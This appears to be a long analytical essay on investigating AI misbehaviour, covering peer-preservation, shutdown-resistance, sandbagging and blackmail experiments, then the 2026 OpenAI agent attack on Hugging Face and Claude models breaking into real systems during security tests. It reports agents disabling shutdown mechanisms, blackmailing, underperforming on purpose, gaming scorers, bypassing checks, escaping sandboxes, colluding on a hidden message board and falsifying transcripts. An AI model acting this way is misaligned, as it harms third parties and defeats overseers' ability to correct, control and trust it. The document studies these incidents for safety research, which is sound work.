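If models resist shutdown only to finish their own work, they should have no reason to stop someone from shutting down a different model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), the University of California study, tested this with eight models. Each had to grade another AI agent or manage the server that held the agent's files, and doing either job properly would lead to the agent's shutdown. Nobody told the model to protect the other agent, and it only found records of how well the two had worked together.

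All eight models protected the other agent in some way. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Other models raised the partner's failing grades or copied its files to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

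Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. A separate Google DeepMind study had found that blackmail and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language. Unfinished work therefore can't explain every case in which a model resists a shutdown. Song's team doesn't know what does, but it lists imitation of the training data, an over-broad aversion to harm, role-play, and a real wish to preserve other models as possibilities.

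A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, narrowed the possible explanations by replacing the at-risk AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The history of cooperation stayed the same. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the two versions. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which is still a problem in a model whose job is to report honestly.

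The replication also found that protective behaviour usually increased with the quality of the relationship, as in the original. The exact rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter and colleagues reran their own unchanged experiment on that model, they got different results, possibly because Google had altered the model or the service that runs it. Investigators who rerun an incident months later may face the same problem without knowing it.

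### Kimi's shortcuts

*Model Incrimination*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a two-step protocol for this kind of testing. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then test them by changing the environment. The paper applies the protocol to six environments where models behave in worrying ways. Nobody knows the true motive in any of them, so the investigators accept an explanation only when several independent experiments support it.

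In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library. The check looked for a common kind of coding error and blocked any new change while errors remained. The library already contained many of these errors, so the check blocked Kimi's own change. Kimi could fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and it often mentioned in its reasoning how much work fixing the errors would take.

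*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how the investigators tested whether Kimi was avoiding work. If it was, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as they removed errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone when asked as an outsider about the same situation, but it never did.

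The smooth fall is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. A single change can have a side effect, but a side effect is less likely to grow in step with the number of errors. The investigators were less sure whether Kimi knew it was defying the user, because the test in which it never sought a narrow review had several possible flaws.

The same approach can reveal a motive that few people would have listed. Gerson and Aditya had DeepSeek R1 take a maths test and then report anything suspicious. R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making the test too easy, to prevent anyone from properly assessing models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a human whistleblower instead, R1 concealed it in only 7.4% of runs, a much larger drop than in other models.

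R1's reasoning suggested that it was motivated by consistency with its earlier self. But it concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had tampered for fun, so whether it protected that copy depended on why the copy had tampered. Removing the note's line expressing hope that R1 would understand also made concealment much less common. The motive did affect R1's behaviour, but its effect depended heavily on the note's wording.

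### Did o3 underperform on purpose?

Gerson and Aditya had also found that R1 and o3 stopped underperforming on arithmetic tests once rewritten materials cleared up a misunderstanding about what the user wanted. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, disputed this explanation for o3. It had changed the consequence of a high score and found that o3 underperformed only when a high score would stop its deployment or remove some of its abilities. If o3 had mistaken the threat for an instruction, other bad consequences should also have made it underperform.

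Gerson and Aditya objected that their prompt began by saying the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. Only a threat to deployment conflicted with that statement, so a confused model would also have reacted only to that threat. They proposed removing the mention of deployment from the prompt and varying the consequences again.

Apollo already had such results, with 200 runs per condition. Under many prompts that did not mention deployment, o3 still underperformed significantly when it stood to lose its deployment or abilities, but not for any of the unrelated consequences. Gerson and Aditya accepted that this answered their objection. They had already conceded that their original conclusion about o3 was too strong, but they remained confident about R1, whose reasoning they could read in full.

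The two sides still disagreed about how much the rewritten materials proved. The Apollo researcher said you can almost always find some change that makes misbehaviour disappear, even in a model trained to underperform on purpose. Gerson and Aditya answered that they had not searched for one. They had designed their changes for R1, solely to remove confusion, and then applied them unchanged to o3.

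Apollo's evidence is stronger for o3 because it shows what the behaviour responds to as well as what stops it. Apollo claims only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's underperformance, not that o3 has a general drive to survive.

Even the R1 result has a weakness. Gerson and Aditya first tried telling R1 that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum mathematical ability, and it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 acknowledged the sentence but then argued that it had to avoid a high score to be deployed. Gerson and Aditya concluded that the sentence had not removed the confusion, but a critic could conclude that R1 wanted to be deployed. The confusion explanation becomes untestable if investigators count every clarification that works as evidence for it and dismiss every one that fails as incomplete.

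### Reversing the consequence

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found a cleaner way to test whether a model cares about a consequence. They gave Claude models transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no. The refusals concerned mass surveillance or experiments designed to distress AI systems, so Claude was likely to approve of them.

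In one version of the prompt, developers would train future models against any behaviour labelled "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. In another version, developers would train against behaviour labelled "compliant", and the error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts, the question and the correct answer were the same, so ordinary confusion about the task should have produced similar error rates. The difference suggests that Opus chose its label partly to influence training.

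Lynch and colleagues then tightened the definition of compliance so that even an ethical refusal clearly counted as non-compliant. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because it now declined to label most cases. The reversal had already shown that the consequence affected Mythos's labels, yet a clearer instruction removed most of the errors. This matters for the shutdown and underperformance disputes because a behaviour that disappears when the instructions become clear may still have had a motive, and the vague instructions may have given the model an excuse to act on it.

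This motive is different from self-preservation. Opus sometimes described the labels as a way of changing future versions of itself, but at other times it objected that training would discourage AI systems in general from refusing harmful requests. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen cases that Claude would care about and did not search as hard for cases that would tempt the other models.

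### What the blackmail experiments changed

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known tests of this kind. Each of sixteen models managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In one version, the company had also turned against a goal in the model's instructions, such as serving American interests. In another, the replacement would have the same goals, so the model had no assigned goal to defend.

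| Model | Blackmail with a threat and a goal conflict | Blackmail with a threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. The table also shows that the same act can have different causes in different models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive only when it had an assigned goal to protect, whereas the threat alone was nearly enough for Claude Opus 4. An investigator who saw only the blackmail message could not have told these cases apart.

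In a related scenario, Anthropic guaranteed that the model would keep its job but gave it a chance to leak secret documents to a company that shared its goal. All sixteen models tested leaked documents at least some of the time. Self-preservation can't explain this result, because leaking did nothing for the model's survival or influence.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make its own models misbehave, and had left them few honest ways to protect their goals. The prompt's wording also mattered. Hopman and colleagues cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18% by deleting a line from the prompt. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, that line told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

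The model still blackmailed someone in almost a fifth of runs without this line, so the line doesn't fully explain the blackmail, and the model may have had a motive of its own. The line drew attention to the threat, encouraged the model to think of itself as having goals and suggested that those goals should continue. Removing it changed all three, so the test can't separate their effects. The result does show that the original rate was a poor measure of how strongly the model wanted to survive.

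In another experiment described in the same post, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. These sentences may not be what leads the model to act, even though they are alarming when quoted.

An outright ban did not eliminate the behaviour either. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. *From 8B to Frontier*, which tested 22 models under instructions ranging from strict to permissive, found that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic largely no longer misbehaved in such scenarios. The 2025 results are therefore more useful for designing these tests than for predicting what current models will do.

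### Changing many things at once

Testing one change at a time can miss a cause. In a case Gerson and Aditya studied, Kimi K2.5 was editing an email to investors when it found that the company's technology helped a government monitor its people. Kimi warned the investors 65% of the time when the company was in Myanmar and almost as often, 59%, when it was in Sweden. But after the researchers removed Kimi's other main reasons for concern, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The country did affect Kimi's behavior, but stronger reasons had hidden that effect in the first comparison.

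UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes an experiment designed to deal with such problems. Researchers chose 12 factors, built 11 environments in which they could switch each factor on or off independently, and tested 23 models in more than 600,000 runs. Switching the factors at random let them estimate each one's effect under many combinations of the others.

Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. They included a threat to the model's operation, human monitoring and a conflict between its goals and those of the people in charge. The other six included the date of the scenario and an explicit instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of. Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour, and roughly 30% to 70% for individual models.

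The two most influential strategic factors were giving the model a goal and putting that goal in conflict with what humans wanted. Each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5, enough to raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Instructions to avoid disapproved actions, or to consult humans when uncertain, also had large effects. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to goal conflicts, but strategic factors as a whole did not become more important with capability.

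UK AISI concludes that one-off cases of bad behaviour partly reflect real misalignment in those situations. The study is good evidence against the view that such behaviour is always random error or confusion. But the figure of one half depends on which 12 factors the researchers chose. The line between the two groups is also debatable, because a model that pursues a goal assigned by its prompt is also following an instruction. UK AISI accepts, too, that a goal conflict might increase bad behaviour just by making the opportunity more noticeable.

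### When the change has side effects

A small edit can also introduce a new cause. In another of Gerson and Aditya's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. It cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt described a serious test of ability and in 56.5% when it described a casual game. The pressure of the test may have had a larger effect than this difference of about 20 points suggests, because the game also gave Kimi a new reason to open the file. Kimi's reasoning showed that the game made it look for a hidden trick.

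Researchers can catch such side effects by comparing the reasoning before and after a change. They can also make two different changes that should both remove the suspected cause but have little else in common. If both work, a shared side effect is a less likely explanation. Gerson and Aditya did this with R1, though both changes also made the threat less prominent.

### When the model notices the test

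A model may suspect that a rebuilt incident is a test, and it is hard to predict how it will then act. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. In the shutdown test, by contrast, Gemini often considered whether getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle, which gave it a reason to resist.

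The blackmail figures are not a true counterfactual test, because the runs were grouped by whether Opus said the scenario was real. The runs in which it said so may have differed in other ways, and Opus may not have believed what it said. Still, the figures suggest that a low rate of misbehaviour in a rebuilt incident is weak evidence that the model would behave well in a real one.

More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. Three Claude models could not reliably tell real tasks run in this software from actual use. But when asked, they could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves revealed which were tests. Investigators who rebuild an incident should therefore reuse as much of the original task as possible, including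 its dull parts, instead of writing a new scenario around the bad action.

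## Disabled safeguards, faulty setups and shared responsibility

Rerunning a model can show investigators what made it act, but not why its test environment had a way out, or why people who saw warning signs let the test continue. Accident researchers have studied such questions for decades, mostly in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Their ideas carry over well to AI companies, although an AI agent, unlike a faulty valve, may look for ways around a safeguard.

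### Layers, interactions and control

The psychologist James Reason separated active failures, unsafe acts by people close to an accident, from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers left in the system long before. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), he compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. A shared password, for example, can cause no trouble for years until the other defences fail at the same time.

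Having several safeguards helps because, if three of them each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. But if a company runs 10,000 agents and each makes one attempt, at least one will almost certainly get past all three. Agents can also search for weaknesses and tell each other about them, so their attempts are no longer independent.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that each step quickly sets off the next, its operators have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding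 complexity. Other researchers objected that some complex and dangerous operations, such as aircraft carriers, run for years with few serious accidents.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she describes people, software and rules at every level of a system as controllers that are supposed to enforce its limits. An investigator asks what each controller was meant to prevent, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Often the action seemed reasonable because the controller's picture of the system was wrong or outdated. For example, an engineer who believes that test agents cannot communicate may treat a strange message as one agent's glitch.

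Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen observed in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990) that people tend to stop at something familiar that they know how to fix. The root cause they name may therefore depend on their profession. A security engineer may stop at a missing permission check, and an alignment researcher at a badly designed reward.

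Looking for organisational causes has a weakness too. After an accident, investigators can find bad habits and ignored messages in almost any organisation, and they seldom examine similar organisations that had no accident. A fault belongs in the explanation only if there is good reason to think events would have gone differently without it.

### Many hands and silent bystanders

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, because holding only the person at the top responsible ignores what everyone else did, and blaming the whole group lets individuals off. At an AI company, judging people this way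 means asking separately about whoever designed the test, whoever gave the agents a shared login and whoever saw the first alert.

A related idea from psychology is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

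The experiment doesn't show that help is less likely in a crowd, though it is often read that way. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, there is an 84% chance that at least one will act. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examines security camera footage of 219 public conflicts. Somebody intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

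These bystanders were strangers with no assigned duties, whereas a company can put a named person on call. Employees may also stay silent for reasons that bystanders don't have, such as fear of a manager or of delaying a product. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) provides closer evidence, finding that employees were less likely to raise a problem with a manager if they thought their colleagues knew about it too. Investigators therefore have reason to look for diffusion of responsibility after an AI incident, but the number of people involved doesn't show that it occurred.

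### Five conditions at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation together point to five conditions that contributed to the attack.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The choice is defensible, but it made the isolation of the test environment much more important. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test.

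The second condition was a shared internal service with internet access. The agents had no direct access themselves, but they could install software through the service, which many research jobs used with the same login. Agents in separate environments could see traces of one another there and began leaving messages. Perrow's theory fits this well, because the service was supplying software as intended and the trouble came from an interaction nobody had planned for.

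Many of the tasks were also impossible as set. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the weakness the agent has to use. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the tasks (22%). If the creators are right, models must have found some correct answers by another route. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers because it did not check the route. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

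The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also let some agents do far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to use the message board.

Finally, people at OpenAI saw several warning signs:

| Date | What they saw | What followed |
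|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the incident in July were still unaware of the board's existence or importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access | Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
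| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The repair in early July illustrates Rasmussen's point. Responders found a security flaw, a familiar kind of problem with a known remedy. They fixed it, removed the shared login from new jobs and wiped the message board by rebuilding the service. But testing resumed with the same impossible tasks and the same persistent model. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

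Perrow's theory is less helpful here because the company's staff had time to intervene. The final break-in was fast, but it came about six weeks after the first sighting of the board.

The response also doesn't look much like bystanders waiting for one another, since the on-call staff investigated on 27 June and made a decision. We can question that decision based on what the responders already knew, which was that agents were using the board to move around the network, though hindsight may make it look worse than it was. The more serious failure was that information did not pass from one group to the next. OpenAI plans to address this with rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

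There may also have been earlier signs. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report in which an unnamed source describes earlier tests where monitoring systems had been disconnected. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention this.

### What the agents did and what they recognised

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

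Many of the other 500 agents on the board had stopped running before the attack began or arrived after its peak, so they can't all be counted as having declined to take part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that were active at the time and had already been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined the attack.

Unclear instructions are a poor explanation for the cheating. The agents were told to use only one specified weakness and that they would fail if they used another approach. METR's finding that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task is based on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. No agent in these samples concluded that the attack was part of the task, but the samples are too small to estimate what proportion of the 700 agents recognised that it was not.

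A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Others had doubts but put them aside when another agent encouraged them. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it now had permission.

This resembles diffusion of responsibility, and one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to carry on. But the agents may have been following an instruction from what they took to be an authority, as OpenAI had trained them to do when working in teams. Investigators could tell these explanations apart by restarting an agent at the moment of doubt and varying what the board contains. If the agent continues when it sees others taking part but has received no instruction, obedience can't be the whole explanation.

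### Competing readings of the attack

OpenAI blames both the models and itself. It names four kinds of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting other agents' goals. It also accepts that it had too few safeguards on internal tests and responded weakly to early signs. Its two accounts differ in emphasis. The technical report calls the incident an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", while the shorter post calls it a "warning shot" for the world. These descriptions are compatible, but someone who reads only the technical report might expect such incidents to remain rare.

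METR's report is more cautious about causes, which lay largely outside its agreed scope. Cotra (2026) went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity and not for METR. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She bases her argument on how quickly the scale, cooperation and ambition of the misbehaviour had grown. That growth is a reason for concern, but "halfway" is an impression, and a trend drawn from a few disclosed incidents is a weak basis for a six-month forecast.

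Other writers who were alarmed did not think the agents were scheming. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the agents were seeking a high score, but argues that such models still could not be trusted to develop their successors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* similarly calls the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. METR's evidence mostly supports this reading, since the agents directed their deception mainly at the scorer.

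Some critics went beyond the evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* claims that the vast majority of the agents explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans, and unanimously decided against informing a human. But METR's search found only a handful that considered telling anyone, so most made no such decision. METR also had an AI analyst label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analyst labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels could overlap, and METR did not check them carefully, but they don't suggest that loyalty was the main motive.

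Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He points out that standard monitoring of network traffic should have revealed it sooner, and that an agent should never be able to alter the record of its own actions. Dubach stresses that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions, so the number of automated actions doesn't by itself make the agents rogue.

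Haldar's point about records deserves more attention than it received. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but some of the transcripts METR received contained false entries. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those METR received.

### What a missing safeguard explains

Haldar advises examining the scaffold closely before considering an alignment explanation. This is sensible for preventing a repeat, since a company can close a gap in its network faster than it can retrain a model. The missing safeguards explain why the agents could reach Hugging Face and why nobody stopped them for days, but not why the agents tried. If OpenAI had run a model that gave up after an hour, the same gap might have gone unnoticed for months.

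If an attack needed both a security gap and a model that would exploit it, removing either would have prevented the attack. There is then no meaningful way to assign each a percentage of the blame, as people sometimes try to do when they call an incident mostly a security failure and only partly an alignment failure.

An experiment OpenAI ran afterwards makes the boundary less clear. A model's rate of attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the scaffold and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Standing instructions are not safeguards in the strict sense, so a large part of the improvement may have come from the model choosing to behave differently. The result therefore doesn't prove that safeguards were the problem, though some commentators may read it that way.

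That would be evidence against a strong general drive for access. It would also mean that the model's restraint depended on instructions. The experiment changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and OpenAI calls the results preliminary. One agent was enough to start the message board, and even a hundredfold reduction would have left about 12 of the 1,200 agents using it.

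### Different models, same fault

The best way to separate the two kinds of cause is to expose different models to the same fault. In this invented example, a company gives two models the same tasks 1,000 times, with and without a gap in the network:

| | Gap closed | Gap open |
|---|---|---|
| Model A breaks out | 0 runs | 60 runs |
| Model B breaks out | 0 runs | 1 run |

The first row shows that Model A needs the gap to break out. But the gap alone doesn't explain what Model A did, because the last column shows that Model B had the same opportunity and almost never took it. If both models had broken out 60 times, the fault or the tasks would be a more likely cause, although the models might also share a tendency from similar training.

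The Hugging Face incident offers part of such a comparison. The internal model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but this doesn't establish that it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. If it also accounted for 95% of the runs, the two models were equally likely to attack. OpenAI removed some of the figures about these runs from METR's report, so readers can't calculate the internal model's attack rate from its share of the attackers.

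A rougher comparison looks at agents that had already found the board. METR received transcripts from 1,074 internal-model agents and 122 Sol agents that had used it. If 95% of the 700 attackers were the internal model and 5% were Sol, then about 62% of the internal-model agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of the Sol agents. This suggests a real difference between the models under the same fault, but it is far from conclusive. The 5% is approximate, METR elsewhere describes it as a share of activity rather than of agents, and the Sol agents may have had less time.

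Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI had released that model to the public, so a peculiarity of the research prototype cannot fully explain what happened. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a third OpenAI model used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the shared service. That model had gone through different final training. But the leftover material gave it an advantage the others lacked, so its success doesn't show that it would have found a way out alone.

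### When a faulty setup trains the model

Defenders of the systems explanation can argue that OpenAI's own tasks and training produced the behaviour, so attributing it to the model's motives only moves the blame from the company to its product. This is a better argument than pointing to the missing filters.

OpenAI's findings support the factual part of this argument. In training, as in the test, tools sometimes failed or tasks could not be completed as intended. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. It took control of the machine to change the time and was rewarded too. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal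 model, as did serious forms of unauthorised communication.

The internal model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available. The fault in the company's infrastructure that later let its agents out may therefore have helped teach them to look for a way out. In Reason's terms, both the fault and this learned tendency would be latent conditions.

OpenAI's evidence that the rewards caused the behaviour is suggestive but incomplete. The company improved its monitors with hindsight to catch the behaviours seen in the incident, and the model was presumably becoming more capable over the same period. The rising rate shows that the behaviour developed alongside training, but to establish the cause, OpenAI would need to train a similar model without those rewards.

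Even if the argument is right, the model's tendency is just as real. A habit that training has rewarded stays with the model wherever it is used, while an impossible task causes trouble only while someone assigns it. If the tasks are to blame, the same model should behave well on solvable ones, or when it has an accepted way to report that a task is broken. If the training is to blame, the model should also use forbidden tools in ordinary work whenever the permitted ones fail.

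Task design alone can't easily explain why the agents helped one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to help others, which an agent concerned only with its own task would have had no reason to do. OpenAI thinks this cooperation spread from training in which agents worked together with permission. If so, fixing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the pressure to cheat but left the models ready to cooperate with any agent that contacted them.

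OpenAI's particular mistakes can't account for similar behaviour elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Those companies had different managers and infrastructure, but they may have used similar tasks and training, so anything they share could still be the cause.

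## The 2026 Claude incidents and their two explanations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. It searched 141,006 runs of cyber security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It then gave two very different explanations of these cases within six weeks.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve secret text. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left access open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look, and Anthropic was running the models without the filters that block hacking in its released products.

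- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated company's systems.
- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records.

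### Two accounts in six weeks

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July, a week after the search began. It called the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic said it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat the real systems it found as part of the exercise, because it had read that there was no internet. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real target.

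The same post contained evidence against this explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems alongside the operational one, but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the internet was real. In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company wrote that it should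 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The two accounts partly explain different things. The open connection made the intrusions possible, and Anthropic still thinks they would not have happened in a sealed environment. In July, it mistakenly used the open connection to explain the models' choices as well. The September account deserves more trust because it rests on experiments, and because a company has little reason to invent a less flattering explanation of its own product.

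The July search had also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked third parties in January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. It reached the real internet at about action 30, settled on its plan by action 70 and published the package around action 1,400. In between, it mostly tried to register an account, which led it to look for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for one.

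Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised the real internet by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning treated only 1% as signs of a real system, attributed 72% to the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

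Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The copies judged each result without the prompt that said there was no internet, so the original model started with much lower prior odds that the internet was real. The copies also answered a direct question that nobody had asked the original. And because good tests include realistic details, a result can look real without being strong evidence that it is.

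But low starting odds can't explain why the model became more confident during the run that it was in a simulation. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 chose its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. This rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost nothing by the time the model published the package, although it had seen far more of the real internet by then. The rate rose again to around 30% late in the run, after the system replaced the model's long history with a summary. That could mean the model's own earlier text had been sustaining its belief, but an earlier summary did not raise the rate.

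Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised that its reply was a private note (27% of the time) than otherwise (13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead.

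One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, made the same error as the July account. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the transcript, and about half when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

### Changing what the model saw

Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the run before it had done any harm, and edited the latest results to look more real or more fake. If the July explanation were right, the model should have held back once it began to doubt that it was in a simulation.

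When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, realistic evidence raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. This contrast is the best evidence against the July account.

A blunter edit did work. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. So the model was not indifferent to real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The line may also have worked partly as a hint, because a system message denying that the host is a replica suggests that someone wants the reader to notice.

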